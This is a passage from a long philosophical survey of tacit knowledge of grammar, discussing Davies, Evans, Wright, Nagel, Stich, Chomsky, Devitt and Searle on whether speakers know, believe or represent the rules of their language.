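Christopher Peacocke reached a similar position in a 1989 paper on when a grammar is psychologically real. He proposed that a rule is real for a speaker if the mechanism by which she understands sentences draws on the information that the rule states. He had earlier placed this kind of explanation between two levels that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished, the task a system performs and the steps it uses to perform it. The rule reader and the memoriser perform the same task, so a description of the task can't separate them. A description of the steps includes too much detail, because two rule readers might draw on the same 15 pieces of information, and so tacitly know the same rules, even if one deals with the letters in order and the other deals with all three at once. This fits Chomsky's view that a grammar describes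 what speakers know and leaves open the steps they go through.

Neural networks are a harder case because each weight may contribute to many answers. Davies doubted that they could have tacit knowledge in his sense, though Céline Budding argues that language models can.

### Does a stomach know how to digest?

A definition of tacit knowledge that mentions only common factors would include too much. A single enzyme in saliva begins to break down the starch in bread, rice and potatoes. It is a common factor in the body's response to every starchy food, but nobody thinks the mouth tacitly knows a rule about starch. Johnson and Lepore describe a familiar objection along these lines. People can't explain how their stomachs "interpret" good food and "reject" bad food, just as they can't explain how they tell good sentences from bad ones. According to the objection, if judging sentences calls for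 tacit knowledge, then sorting food should too.

Fodor answered that a representation of the rules a speaker follows is among the causes of her behaviour, and that digestion has no such cause. Davies can't rely on this answer if "representation" means a stored rule, since he also allows built-in rules. Johnson and Lepore mention another difference that he can use. Someone who understands Italian and hears "sta nevicando" comes to believe that the speaker has said it is snowing. That belief is about something, whereas neither the bread in a stomach nor the sugar it becomes is about anything.

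Davies therefore required the explanation to involve content. The component must connect states that represent something, and the rule must describe how the things they represent are related. Unlike the enzyme, the component for b qualifies, since it leads from a state that represents the letter to a state that represents a sound.

This requirement also resolves the otherwise awkward case of the cyclist. If he simply steers into each fall, a single mechanism may work at all speeds and angles of lean, making it a common factor in everything the equation covers. But nothing in him has to represent his speed or the radius of his curve, so the mechanism does not connect the quantities that the equation connects. He may tacitly know a cruder rule, to steer into the fall until it stops, if his sense of balance represents the fall.

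Thermostats are harder to exclude. In an old-fashioned one, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch when the temperature drops below, say, 19 degrees. The same strip controls the switch at 18 degrees and at 10. Its bend also carries information about the temperature, as a tree's rings carry information about its age. If carrying information in this sense is enough for content, the thermostat tacitly knows when to turn on the heating.

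We can exclude the thermostat by asking whether we need to mention content to explain what it does. We don't, because we can explain all its behavior by describing how the strip bends and closes the switch. The reader, however, responds in the same way to a printed b, a capital B and a handwritten one, which differ in shape but are all the letter b. If we described only the shapes, we would miss why she treats them alike. This difference seems real, but it is one of degree. A thermostat with several kinds of sensor, all feeding one estimate of the temperature, would be a little more like the reader.

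Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, imagines a man who carries a spare heart inside him and can experiment with it without being aware of doing so. When he wonders what someone's heart will do after three flights of stairs, the spare heart runs through the climb, and the answer "120 beats per minute" comes to mind. The spare heart's size, layout and muscle strength each affect a whole class of his answers, so if its muscle weakened, all the answers that depend on muscle would change together. His questions and answers are thoughts about hearts, so they have content. Heal concludes that, on Evans and Davies's account, he has a tacit theory of the heart simply because he has a heart he can consult. She admits that this is odd in two ways. His theory can't be false as long as other people's hearts are like his spare one, and it makes no sense to suppose that he has forgotten part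 of it.

Heal used the example in a debate about how people predict one another's thoughts. Some philosophers believe we use a tacit theory of the mind, while others believe we use our own minds as models of other people's. If a spare heart counts as a theory of hearts, then a mind used as a model counts as a theory of minds, and the two sides no longer disagree.

It seems better to say that the man has no theory. An engineer can get correct answers by testing a model wing in a wind tunnel, but the wing merely conforms to the laws of airflow, as any wing does. The spare heart likewise conforms to the laws that govern hearts. The account could exclude the heart by requiring every step to represent something, including those between the question and the answer. Between the man's question and his answer, a muscle contracts and blood moves, and neither represents anything, whereas each component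 of the rule reader leads from one representation to another.

Simon Blackburn worried that tacit knowledge becomes trivial. Anyone who can do something has some internal mechanism that enables her to do it. If that mechanism always counts as tacit knowledge of whatever theory describes the ability, then to say that a speaker tacitly knows her grammar is only to say that she can speak. But the memoriser has a mechanism that enables him to read all 125 strings perfectly, and he does not tacitly know the 15 rules, so a claim of tacit knowledge can be false of someone whose performance is flawless. The worry remains for rules that cover a single case, since any mechanism that produces the one response is trivially common to all the responses under such a rule. The account can therefore separate knowing a rule from fitting it only when the rule covers many cases.

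### How far do causes narrow down the rules?

Other sets of rules give the same pronunciations as the 15 rules and the list of 125. A reader might have 30 rules, five for first consonants and 25 for endings such as "-at" and "-ig", and need two for each string. If she lost the rule for "-at", she would be unable to read exactly five strings, which could never happen to a reader with 15 rules. We can therefore tell all three sets apart by observing learning and loss.

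Some rival sets of rules are harder to tell apart. Evans's small language needs a rule for each of its twenty words and a twenty-first for combining them, which makes a sentence true if the thing named fits the predicate. But Evans described only twenty states in the speaker. Wright objected that nothing in the speaker then corresponds to the twenty-first rule, which the theory can't do without. One could avoid the problem by writing the method of combination into each of the ten predicate rules, leaving twenty rules. But then it isn't obvious which of the two theories a speaker tacitly knows, since she might learn and forget words in the same way on either.

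Davies suggested looking at how people revise what they know. Suppose the school announces that its pupils will now read from right to left, and gives the example of saying "bat" as "tab". If a pupil has a separate component for the order of the sounds, this lesson could change how she reads all 125 strings. If the order is part of each letter's rule, the lesson changes only the rules for the letters in "bat", and she still reads "hen" as before. So a twenty-first rule, or a sixteenth in the case of reading, can have a state of its own, and experiments can test Wright's point.

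Wright had a more basic objection. Evans preferred the theory with word meanings because it matches the causes of understanding. But someone could account for the same evidence by keeping the plain list of 100 sentence meanings and adding, as a separate fact about the brain, that one state helps to explain the understanding of all ten sentences about John. Wright asked why we should then suppose that the state has anything to do with what "John" means.

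The obvious reply to Wright's objection is that the added facts would contain nearly everything Evans wanted to say. To group the right ten sentences, we have to mention that they all contain the name "John", and to explain what the shared state contributes, we have to say that it makes the hearer take each sentence to be about John. Someone who accepts all this seems to have little reason not to call it the meaning of the name. But Wright's objection does show that causal evidence tells us more about how the work is divided among the rules than about how each rule represents its subject. The component for b might represent the rule "b stands for this sound" or "the second letter of the alphabet stands for this sound". Both rules cover the same 25 strings, and the losses would be the same. The common factor alone doesn't decide between them, though other evidence might, such as whether the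 reader has any idea of alphabetical order.

Wright also objected that Evans's account is circular. It explains knowing a name by what a person does with it if she knows the predicates, and knowing a predicate by what she does with it if she knows the names. Wright granted that our ordinary idea of understanding words is circular in the same way, but he expected a better account of a disposition. The circle looks harmless if we define all the states together, much as two equations can fix two unknowns although neither can fix them alone. The rule reader's 15 components jointly produce 125 pronunciations, and each component's role is its place in that arrangement.

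Wright's own proposal compares speakers to homing pigeons. To explain how a pigeon finds its way back from an unfamiliar place, we might write a program that takes in what the bird can sense and calculates where it should fly. We could then ask whether the pigeon embodies the program, without supposing that it knows the program as a navigator knows his charts. Similarly, philosophers could work out a theory of meaning without experiments and leave scientists to discover whether speakers embody it. Wright saw no reason why there should be one brain state for each rule.

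Wright admitted that what it means for a system to embody information still needed explaining. Alexander Miller, in *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), argues that Wright's proposal presupposes Evans and Davies's account, including what Davies calls the mirror constraint, which requires the structure of the theory to match the structure of the causes. That seems right, at least if embodying a program means more than behaving as if one were running it, since otherwise the memoriser would embody the 15 rules.

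Whether this answers Quine depends on what he was asking. Johnson and Lepore distinguish a demand to show that there could be evidence for one set of rules over its rivals from a demand to show that there is such evidence. The first demand would be easy to meet. If people under hypnosis wrote down one particular grammar, that would be evidence of a sort, but they don't. Johnson and Lepore think Quine was asking for actual evidence. Studies of brain damage and invented words supply some evidence for the rules of reading aloud. Wright complained in 1986 that philosophers working on theories of meaning had relied on their intuitions about sentences and gathered no data on how people learn or lose a language. The most telling evidence for the rule about relative clauses would be a speaker who, after an injury, began to accept "What did Anna meet the man who wrote?" and every other sentence of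 that kind, while the rest of her English stayed the same.

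## Is it still knowledge if its owner can neither recognise it nor reason with it?

Even if such evidence showed that a single state in the speaker's brain produced her verdicts on every sentence like the one about Anna, she would still be unable to state the rule, and she might not recognise it if a linguist stated it for her. Thomas Nagel thought that recognition decided whether such a state was knowledge.

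Nagel (1969), in *Linguistics and Epistemology*, asked how the concept of knowledge could enter into Chomsky's theory. He took psychoanalysis as his model because analysts already credit people with knowledge and beliefs that they can't express. Suppose an analyst suspects that a patient resents his brother. Even if the suspicion fits everything the patient does, Nagel also required that the patient be able to acknowledge the resentment as his own "from the inside". It isn't enough for the patient to infer the resentment from the quarrels and forgotten birthdays, because a stranger could learn of it the same way.

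Nagel believed that speakers often recognise a rule they have conformed to for years when they hear it stated accurately. He proposed that we have good reason to speak of knowledge wherever such recognition is possible in principle, even if the person never formulates what he knows.

Nagel's test is close to Dummett's idea of implicit knowledge but harder to pass. Dummett's good speller agrees, after a little thought, that he doubles the final consonant only when the last syllable is stressed. If he reaches that answer by checking the rule against "referring" and "proffering", he is observing his own responses, and Nagel would not count his agreement. The feeling of recognition can also mislead. Many people would accept "i before e, except after c" as a rule they spell by, yet they write "seize" and "weird" without hesitation.

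Nagel offered recognition as one reason for ascribing knowledge, so there could be other reasons to say that speakers know rules no ordinary speaker could recognise. But he had already said that a good fit with behaviour isn't one, and without some other reason, speakers know only the rules they would recognise. That divides a grammar in a strange place. A speaker might recognise the rule for forming questions but not the one about c-command, though the same mechanism could be responsible for both. Which rules speakers know would also depend heavily on how well the linguist explained them. Nagel could reply that recognition "in principle" allows for plain wording and patient teaching. After three years of linguistics a student will certainly accept the rule about c-command, but by then she has tried it on hundreds of sentences, which again means observing her own responses.

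Nagel's question was only about when the word "knowledge" is appropriate. John Searle later made the stricter demand that any unconscious mental state be accessible to consciousness in principle.

### The marks of ordinary knowledge

In *What Every Speaker Knows*, Stich partly agreed with Nagel. To justify saying that speakers know the rules, and don't merely have intuitions that the rules describe, one has to find something that their knowledge would explain. Recognising the rules from the inside would be enough, but Stich denied that speakers do this. Someone who studies the rules of a modern grammar has to work out what they imply about particular sentences and then compare the results with his own intuitions. However long he studies, he never feels that he knew the rules all along.

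Stich tested nobody and relied on his own experience and that of other people who had read such grammars. He is surely right about c-command, but his claim is probably too strong for simpler rules, since people sometimes recognise a rule of spelling or grammar as one they already follow.

Stich also said that a person who knows a fact has usually thought of it at some time and, if she is honest and nothing is wrong with her, will say it is true when asked. At the very least, she can understand some statement of it. Speakers' relation to the rules of grammar has none of these features, and Stich pointed out that some competent speakers could never come to understand the rules at all.

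This doesn't prove that speakers don't know the rules, because Stich said only that people can commonly recognise what they know and reason with it. A man may know the way to his office without ever having thought about it. But when a case is this unusual, people who call it knowledge should have to show what the word adds. Stich also noticed that they always claim speakers know the rules of a grammar, never its definitions. A grammar needs both, because the rule that moves the "is" after the subject can't be applied without a definition of "subject".

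Gilbert Harman had suggested a compromise in 1967, which Stich quotes. Speakers can judge that a sentence is ambiguous, that two sentences mean the same, or that a string of words is unacceptable. Harman was willing to call this ability tacit knowledge, but as knowledge about the output of a grammar. Typically only a linguist would know the rules themselves. Similarly, someone who has used a coffee machine for years knows what each button produces but may know nothing about the program inside.

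An argument by Ernest LePore, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how ordinary some of this knowledge is. Cinderella hears Arabella shout "It's almost midnight!" and starts running. To explain this, we have to suppose she believes that Arabella uttered that sentence, that it means it is almost midnight, and that Arabella is telling the truth. If Cinderella knew no English, she might hear the same words and stay where she was. Her belief about what the sentence means also combines with her other beliefs. If she thought Arabella was lying, she would go on dancing, and if the prince knew no English, she could translate for him.

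LePore's argument covers only the meanings of particular sentences. In *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, Waights Hickman defends the broader view that speakers have rationally accessible knowledge of semantic principles as well as semantic facts. This is plausible for words, since speakers can say what "midnight" means, but less plausible for the principles by which words combine. Most English speakers can see that "Every poet respects some sculptor" might be about one sculptor whom all the poets respect or about a different one for each poet, but few could say what makes both readings possible.

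### States that lead to beliefs without being beliefs

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argued that speakers do not believe the rules of their grammar. He introduced the term "subdoxastic" for states that carry information and help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs, and he counted the states that store grammatical information as a prime example. If he is right, and if knowing a rule requires believing it, then speakers do not know the rules of their grammar.

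Two of his other examples come from experiments on vision. Bela Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one copy to each eye. The pattern looked flat when the copies were identical, but when Julesz moved a patch of dots sideways in one copy, the patch seemed to float in front of the rest or lie behind it. Viewers could report this but could not say why they believed it. Something in the visual system must have registered how far the patch had moved.

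E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly said she looked more attractive in that one, but they couldn't say why, and they generally couldn't find any difference between the pictures. Presumably some state in the men had registered the size of the pupils.

Stich thought that such states differ from beliefs in two ways, one of which is access. A normal, cooperative adult who believes something will generally say so when asked. Nobody can report the mismatch between the images in their two eyes, or the rules of their grammar, in this way. Stich made an exception for the repressed beliefs of psychoanalysis, because some mechanism is supposed to block access the person would otherwise have. The pupils are a less clear case, because some of the men might have noticed them if Hess had drawn their attention to the eyes.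 Stich suggested that a question about the pupils would produce a new belief, whereas asking a woman her mother's maiden name brings to mind a belief she already had.

He thought the other difference, which he called inferential isolation, made this plausible. A belief can combine with almost any other belief to yield a new one. Suppose your language system stores a certain rule, and you believe that if that rule belongs to your grammar, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if you came to believe that the rule belongs to your grammar, perhaps from reading it in a book, you probably would, even if the book was wrong. Similarly, one of Hess's men who noticed that the girl's earlobes were larger in the retouched picture would not conclude that several of her features were larger, unless he also became aware that her pupils were larger.

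The isolation also works in the other direction. A psychologist could use instrument readings to persuade you that a dot falls slightly nearer your nose on one retina than on the other. But that belief would not put your visual system into the state that makes the dot look closer.

Gareth Evans made a similar distinction when he remarked that a belief serves many projects, and that its influence on any one of them depends on the believer's other beliefs. Wright (1986) takes up Evans's example of a rat that learns to avoid a poisonous food. The rat uses what it has learned only to avoid that food, whereas a woman who believes her soup contains cyanide might serve it to an enemy, or swallow a spoonful a day in the hope of becoming immune.

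A stored rule of grammar looks more like what the rat has, because it serves only to connect sentences with their meanings. This holds even when people write poems, make puns or break the rules on purpose. An actor playing a foreigner, for example, can't start from the rule and work out how to break it unless he has studied grammar. He has to try out sentences and keep the ones that sound wrong to him.

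### Beliefs that also fall short

Even beliefs don't always meet these standards. A man might unconsciously believe that his brother despises him, but deny it if asked. Yet he turns down a job in his brother's city, reads an insult into a friendly letter and drinks too much before family dinners. He can't report the belief, but it combines with his other beliefs, such as where his brother lives, to influence many things he does. So a speaker's inability to report a rule doesn't by itself show that she doesn't believe it.

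People also fail to put their beliefs together. A woman may know that the shops close on public holidays and that tomorrow is a public holiday, and still plan to go shopping tomorrow. A reminder from a friend is enough to correct her, but no reminder would help with the rule of grammar. Even if a speaker were shown the claim about Chomsky and thought hard about it, the rule in her language system would still contribute nothing to her reasoning.

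Delusions are a harder test, because they can be conscious and still oddly isolated. Some patients insist that an impostor has replaced their wife, but go on living with the supposed impostor and never ask the police to look for their real wife. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a belief. If it is, beliefs can be much more isolated than Evans allowed. Even so, the patient can reason from his delusion, and may conclude, for instance, that the impostor must have studied his wife's habits.

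So neither access nor integration works as a strict test for belief. But the repressed belief still combines with others, and the patient can state his delusion and argue from it, while the speaker cannot state her rule, argue from it or combine it with her beliefs. If her state counted as a belief, the concept would seem to have little content left.

Speakers also lack the concepts they would need to believe the rules of their grammar. Nobody can believe that soup contains cyanide without some idea of what cyanide is, and hardly any speaker has the idea of c-command. Stich's Bedouin could know that he must turn *this* way without having heard of degrees. A speaker can't do the same with a general rule, because she can't point to a relation that holds between parts of an unlimited number of sentences.

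This argument is awkward for anyone who thinks that children learn a language by forming hypotheses about it, because a child can't form a hypothesis about noun phrases without some concept of a noun phrase. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Davies held that tacit knowledge uses concepts that the person possesses only tacitly. For example, the child's language system would treat all noun phrases alike, though she could not wonder whether Turkish has any. That may well describe her accurately, but it can't help to show that tacit knowledge is knowledge, because whether she has a concept she can't think with is just as questionable as whether she knows a rule she can't reason with.

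Stich concluded more modestly, and it seems rightly, that a state can carry the information that something is so without being the belief that it is so. On his account, a state represents a fact to the extent that it resembles the belief in that fact, whether in its causes, the other states it leads to by inference, or its other effects. He set no minimum degree of resemblance and left it to the needs of each inquiry. This makes it easy to say that the speaker's state has content, perhaps too easy, since a thermostat's metal strip also resembles a belief about the temperature in some of its causes and effects.

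### Does she need reasons?

Speakers' judgements about sentences raise a mild form of the problem of justification. In *What Every Speaker Knows*, Stich noted that someone can usually offer some evidence for a long-standing belief. But if you ask her why one sentence sounds more like a second than a third, she can say only that it does, just as she might say only that her back hurts. Stich took this to support his view that she learns of the resemblance only when she hears the sentences. Tienson (1983), in *Linguistic Competence*, similarly treats competence as a system that produces knowledge not already in the mind, and denies that speakers know the rules.

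The contrast is less sharp than Stich made it. Most people who know that Lima is the capital of Peru could not say where they learned it. They might say they must have heard it at school, but a speaker can likewise explain her verdict by saying she has spoken English all her life. Both seem to know, so a verdict can be knowledge even if the person can't give reasons for it.

Rules of grammar differ from ordinary beliefs. Imagine two sisters with exactly the same grammar in their heads. One acquired it by listening to English, while the other's brain happened to develop into that state before she had heard a word. If the grammar were an ordinary true belief, we would say that only the first sister had knowledge, because the second was just lucky. A linguist would not distinguish between them in this way, because both have the same competence and it explains their speech equally well.

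Someone who thinks reliable processes provide justification could still favour the first sister, since listening to people generally gives a child a grammar like theirs. But that assumes her grammar is about the English spoken around her and could be wrong about it, which Chomsky came to deny.

Chomsky had also appealed to the rationalist doctrine of innate knowledge. Nagel objected, and Stich agreed, that the rationalists were thinking of necessary truths, whose opposite we can't imagine and which could serve as a foundation for the rest of our knowledge. The principles of universal grammar are different, because anyone can imagine a language that forms questions by reversing the order of the words. If children are born expecting that no language will do this, they are right only because of what human languages happen to be like.

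### Cognizing, and knowing how

According to The New York Review of Books, Chomsky was irritated by the question of whether children's innate grasp of universal grammar is properly called knowledge, and told his critics to say that children "cognize" it instead. The word was also meant to cover people's grasp of the grammar of their own language. It avoids an argument about what "know" means in English, and Chomsky was surely entitled to a technical term.

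In *Knowledge of Language* (1986), Chomsky distinguished between knowing a rule and knowing that it is a rule of one's language. Smith emphasises this distinction in *Why We Still Need Knowledge of Language* (2006), because linguists know that certain rules belong to the language, while speakers need not. Stich had argued mainly that speakers don't know that a given rule belongs to their grammar, and Chomsky could agree. But if knowing a rule only means that the rule operates in one's head, Stich can ask again what calling this "knowing" adds.

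Slezak, in *Linguistic Explanation and ‘Psychological Reality’*, compares the argument over "know" and "cognize" with one over Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that judging distance with two eyes implicitly contains reasoning like a surveyor's. A surveyor sights an object from two stations and calculates its distance from the angles. If a person's eyes are 6.5 centimetres apart, her lines of sight meet at about 3.7 degrees when she looks at something a metre away, and at about 1.9 degrees at two metres. So the angle determines the distance, though nobody is aware of working it out. Descartes's critic Celia Wolf-Devine distinguishes between saying that we know the distance by "natural geometry" and saying that we actually use geometry. Slezak thinks her complaint rests on the same misunderstanding he finds in Chomsky's critics. Her distinction seems fair, though. Whether the brain calculates from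 the angle or gets the distance some other way is a question about the brain, and choosing between "know" and "cognize" doesn't answer it.

The new word "cognize" also needs a definition. Balcarras (2023), in *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, tries the most natural one, that to cognize a grammar is to be in a computational state with a certain causal role. Roughly, when a speaker hears a sentence, the state enables her to give it the sound, structure and meaning that the grammar assigns to it. The definition must add "other things being equal", since real speakers get distracted and run out of memory. Balcarras argues that anyone who meets these conditions for one grammar also meets them for many others, including some that assign different meanings to the same sentences. Two grammars that differ only over sentences too long for anyone to finish illustrate the difficulty.

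If Balcarras is right, there is no single grammar that a speaker cognizes, and cognizing can't explain why her words mean one thing rather than another. He accepts that one could instead give up the definition of cognizing and look for a different account. He prefers the first conclusion but says he doesn't know which is correct. Either way, replacing "know" with "cognize" doesn't answer Quine's question about which grammar is in the speaker's head.

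Other philosophers kept the word "knowledge" but took it to mean knowing how. This is attractive because nobody expects a swimmer to state the principles of swimming or reason from them. Chomsky objected that competence can't be an ability. Smith mentions Chomsky's example of people who temporarily lose the ability to speak and understand because of an impairment, but whose competence may remain intact. If competence were simply that ability, they would have lost it too.

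The example doesn't refute the idea of know-how altogether. A pianist with a broken wrist can't play, but we would still say she knows how to. Her know-how must then be something in her that outlasts the ability, and the same goes for the speaker. The linguists and their critics were arguing about what that something is and whether it contains rules.

In *Language and Problems of Knowledge*, a 1986 lecture, Chomsky holds that the language in a person's head underlies both her knowing how to speak and her knowing that certain sounds have certain meanings. Collins (2022), in *Chomsky, Cognizing, and Tacit Knowledge*, likewise holds that neither "knowing how" nor "knowing that" fits what Chomsky had in mind. Collins takes the phrase "knowledge of language" mainly to mark out what linguists are trying to explain, without committing them to any particular kind of state as the explanation. Read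 this way, the phrase is harmless, but only because it no longer implies that speakers know the rules.

### Can a speaker be ignorant of her own language?

Michael Devitt, who had defended the know-how view in the 1990s, went further in *Ignorance of Language* (2006). He argued that someone could be competent in a language without representing it or knowing anything about it. According to Devitt, linguists study the sentences people speak and write, not the speakers' minds. He compared sentences to horseshoes, which anyone can study without knowing what went on in the blacksmith's head.

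Devitt held that a speaker's competence has to "respect" the rules of her language, which means that something in her must produce and understand sentences in accordance with them. But he saw no significant evidence that this something contains representations of the rules. Stich had made the related point in 1971 that there are indefinitely many procedures for telling good sentences from bad ones, and only some of them refer to the rules of the grammar.

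Smith replied that you could trip over a horseshoe and examine it with no idea what it was for, but you couldn't find a sentence this way, because sound waves contain no subjects or relative clauses. Smith concluded that the properties linguists describe depend on the minds of people who hear sounds as language, so studying sentences is a way of studying those minds.

This is a good reply to the comparison with horseshoes, but it doesn't settle whether speakers represent rules. On that question, Smith agreed with Devitt that we should doubt whether speakers have propositional knowledge of the rules, but he denied that Chomsky had ever said they do. Chomsky said that knowing a language involves "internal representation of a generative procedure", which Smith reads as a weaker claim. Slezak also accuses Devitt of attributing to Chomsky a view of representation that Chomsky had explicitly rejected.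 Devitt had said in the book that he took no firm stand on how to interpret Chomsky and cared more about whether the view was true.

Smith's best argument is about structure. "John is easy to please" and "John is eager to please" differ by one word, but in the first somebody else pleases John, and in the second John does the pleasing. Everyone who knows English understands the difference. Both sentences reach the ear only as a series of sounds, so Smith asked how a mechanism could register this difference without representing the two structures in some way. Smith quotes Georges Rey, who thinks nobody has proposed any other serious theory of how brains do this.

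The argument supports the representation of structures, which Smith distinguished from the representation of rules. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, a speaker's language system has to treat "the man who is tall" as a unit. But it need not contain a statement that the "is" after the subject moves to the front. It might be built to work that way, like the shop till whose circuit always adds a fifth to the price. If so, Devitt is right that the rules needn't be represented, but wrong that a speaker could be competent without representing anything about her language. Smith remarked that Chomsky's real view comes dangerously close to Devitt's claim of ignorance.

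### How much of this is about a word?

By 1973, Harman's view had changed considerably. In his book *Thought*, he argued that perception involves inference and that we use the stimulation of our senses the way we use beliefs in inference. He concluded that there was some reason to say that we believe even the stimulations of our retinas, though he suggested that it might be impossible to put into words what such a belief would be about.

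Stich accepted that perception involves inference but denied that only beliefs can take part in it. He argued that the choice between using "belief" broadly and using "inference" broadly is more than verbal, because the states we ordinarily call beliefs may work differently from the rest. If they do, and we stretch "belief" to cover them all, we will need a new word for the states we used to call beliefs. He also suspected that it is no accident that the states we can report are the ones that combine freely with each other, though he couldn't say what mechanism connects the two properties.

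The same test applies to the other disputes. If two people agree that a speaker has a state with the content of a rule, that it causes her verdicts, and that she can neither recognise the rule nor reason with it, they can disagree only about whether to call the state knowledge. Much of the argument between Chomsky and his early critics was of this kind. But Smith and Devitt disagree about what is in the speaker's head, so they would still disagree if they stopped using the word "knowledge".

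Still, even a choice of word can lead people to expect the wrong things. Chomsky mentions in his 1986 lecture that a person can be honestly mistaken about her own language. She might say that she always uses "whom" for a direct object when she actually says "who". If her grammar were another of her beliefs, she would be contradicting herself, and she ought to drop one of the two beliefs once someone pointed this out. But a recording of her own voice would probably change her mind about how she speaks, and she would go on saying "who".

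## Is the idea of a permanently unconscious rule confused?

Stich and Devitt doubted that speakers know the rules of their grammar, but both thought the claim made sense and asked what supported it. In 1990 the philosopher John Searle argued that the claim could not be true. Nagel had counted a rule as knowledge only if people recognised it. Searle went further and said that if a state's owner could never become conscious of it, the state is not about anything, so it can't have a rule as its content.

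Searle's connection principle is that every unconscious mental state must be accessible to consciousness in principle. This still allows for many unconscious mental states. You believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris even when you are thinking about lunch, and a man may hate his father without being able to admit it to himself. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle calls such states "shallow unconscious". A "deep unconscious" mental state would be one that could not become conscious even in principle, and he thinks there are none. In his view, what cognitive scientists describe as deep unconscious rules are, if anything, facts about the brain, like the fatty coating that insulates nerve fibres, which people need in order to think but which is not itself a thought.

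### Wanting water and wanting H2O

Searle's argument starts from the difference between states that really are about something and states that we only describe that way. Philosophers call being about something "intentionality". We might say that water running downhill tries to reach the bottom and works out the easiest way round the rocks. Searle calls this as-if intentionality, and warns that if we took it literally, everything would have a mind. But we speak literally when we say that a man fast asleep believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado.

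Real intentional states also represent their objects in a particular way, which Searle calls their aspectual shape. A man who has never heard of hydrogen can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, although water is H2O. He can also think of Venus as the Morning Star without thinking of it as the Evening Star, although it is both.

Nothing in the man's behaviour could make it true that he wants water rather than H2O, since whatever he does to get one also gets him the other. Asking him doesn't settle it either, because we would have to know what he means by "water" and "H2O". Searle says the same of facts about the man's neurons. If a law connected a certain pattern of firing with the desire for water, a scientist with a perfect brain scanner could infer what the man wanted. But it would still be an inference, because a description of firing neurons is not a description of a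 desire. Searle claims that these facts, even taken together, don't amount to wanting water under one aspect and not the other. He insists that this is not a claim about how hard it is to find out what someone wants.

When the sleeping man isn't dreaming, the only thing going on in his head is the activity of neurons. Yet his belief about Denver has an aspectual shape, which neurons lack. Searle answers that something in the man's brain can cause a conscious thought that does have this shape. We describe the brain state by the thought it could produce, just as we call a liquid bleach because of what it would do to cloth, even while it is in the bottle. Repression or brain damage may stop the thought from ever occurring, but the state still has the power to cause it.

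If a brain state can't produce a conscious thought, nothing gives it an aspectual shape, so it isn't about anything. Assuming the state behind a speaker's verdicts could never produce a conscious thought of the rule about c-command, that state wouldn't be about the rule.

### Plants, eyes and a dog

Searle also proposed a replacement for deep unconscious rules. People once said that a plant turns towards the sun because it is seeking the light it needs to survive. Since Darwin, biologists have given two separate explanations, neither of which mentions a purpose. A hormone called auxin makes the shaded side of the stem grow faster, so the stem bends towards the light. And plants that bend this way are more likely to survive.

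Searle wanted cognitive science to make the same change. When you turn your head ten degrees to the left while reading, your eyes turn about ten degrees to the right, which is useful because it keeps the page from blurring. A short chain of neurons from the inner ear to the eye muscles produces this movement, so there is no need to credit the visual system with an unconscious rule to move the eyes as far as the head in the opposite direction. Searle thought that rules of grammar would be explained similarly, with a mechanism in the brain producing speech that has a certain pattern and the linguist's rule describing that pattern.

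Searle mocked explanations that appeal to deep unconscious rules by suggesting that we might as well explain why people can't see infrared light with the rule "if it is infrared, don't see it". Chomsky replied that this rule only restates the fact it is meant to explain. It is like a rule for rejecting one particular bad sentence, whereas the principles of universal grammar are supposed to explain why many different sentences are bad. Chomsky was right about that, and the rule for moving the eyes is better than the infrared rule because it at least covers every angle. But a principle can cover many cases without anything in the system representing it, as the equation for the cyclist does.

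The comparison with Darwin therefore doesn't tell us which explanations will survive. Hobbs, in *Matter, Levels, and Consciousness*, distinguishes levels of description, which are convenient ways of talking, from levels of organisation, which correspond to something in nature. Talk of what plants want turned out to be only a level of description, because the chemistry was simple enough for biologists to do without it. Cells and tissues turned out to be levels of organisation. Hobbs thinks it is too early to know which of these the rules in cognitive science resemble. He accuses Searle of believing only in neurons and conscious experience, and says that if we grant this, Searle's conclusion follows at once, without the six steps of his argument.

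That accusation is too strong for Searle's later work. In *The Explanation of Cognition*, Searle (1997) accepts that levels above the neurons can be real and have effects. His example is a man in England who drives on the left because he is following the rule. Searle asks cognitive scientists to show that their unconscious rules are real in the same way. He illustrates the difficulty with his dog, Ludwig.

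Ludwig, the dog in Searle's example, is good at catching tennis balls that bounce off a wall. Searle attacks the kind of explanation in which Ludwig unconsciously follows a rule about where to jump, based on the angle at which the ball hits the wall, its speed on impact, its elasticity and air friction. Searle finds it odd to credit a dog with so much mathematics. He also complains that this explanation leaves out the most obvious fact about Ludwig, that he is conscious and trying to catch the ball.

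Searle lists eight features of ordinary rule-following, and says that the supposed rule in the dog Ludwig's head clearly has only two of them: its content causes the behaviour, and it has an aspectual shape. The other six are true of a driver who follows the rule of keeping left, but none seems to be true of the dog. The driver can become conscious of his rule and understands its words. He regards driving on the right as a mistake, though he could choose to do it. He can swerve around a parked car because he knows the rule allows for exceptions, and he applies the rule at a particular time.

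This is a good reason to deny that the dog follows a rule as the driver does. But tacit knowledge, as Davies defines it, does not require choice or an understanding of exceptions. It requires an internal state that has the rule's content and causes the behaviour. These two requirements are close to the two features that Searle lets the cognitive scientist keep, at least for the sake of argument. He doubts that those features can occur without the other six, but apart from the connection principle he gives little reason for this doubt. As for the mathematics, the dog may just adjust his leap as he watches the ball. The elaborate rule would then be meaningful but false of him, and we could discover this by experiment.

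Searle's other worry is that explanations of this kind are too easy to give. A stone dropped from a cliff falls a distance of ½gt² in t seconds. One could say that the stone's task is to compute this function and that it does so by falling. The usual answer is that the stone contains no representations for a computation to work on. Searle accepts that this would exclude the stone, but asks what makes anything inside a dog or a person a representation. He says he has found no satisfactory answer in the literature.

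### Does the argument prove too much?

Kirk Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, believes that the principle is true but that Searle's argument for it fails. The problem is Searle's claim that a sleeping man's neurons are not enough to give his belief its aspectual shape. "Not enough" could mean that no description of the neurons logically implies that he has the belief. Even if that is true, the neurons might still cause him, by natural law, to have a belief with that shape, and then we wouldn't need to bring in a possible conscious thought.

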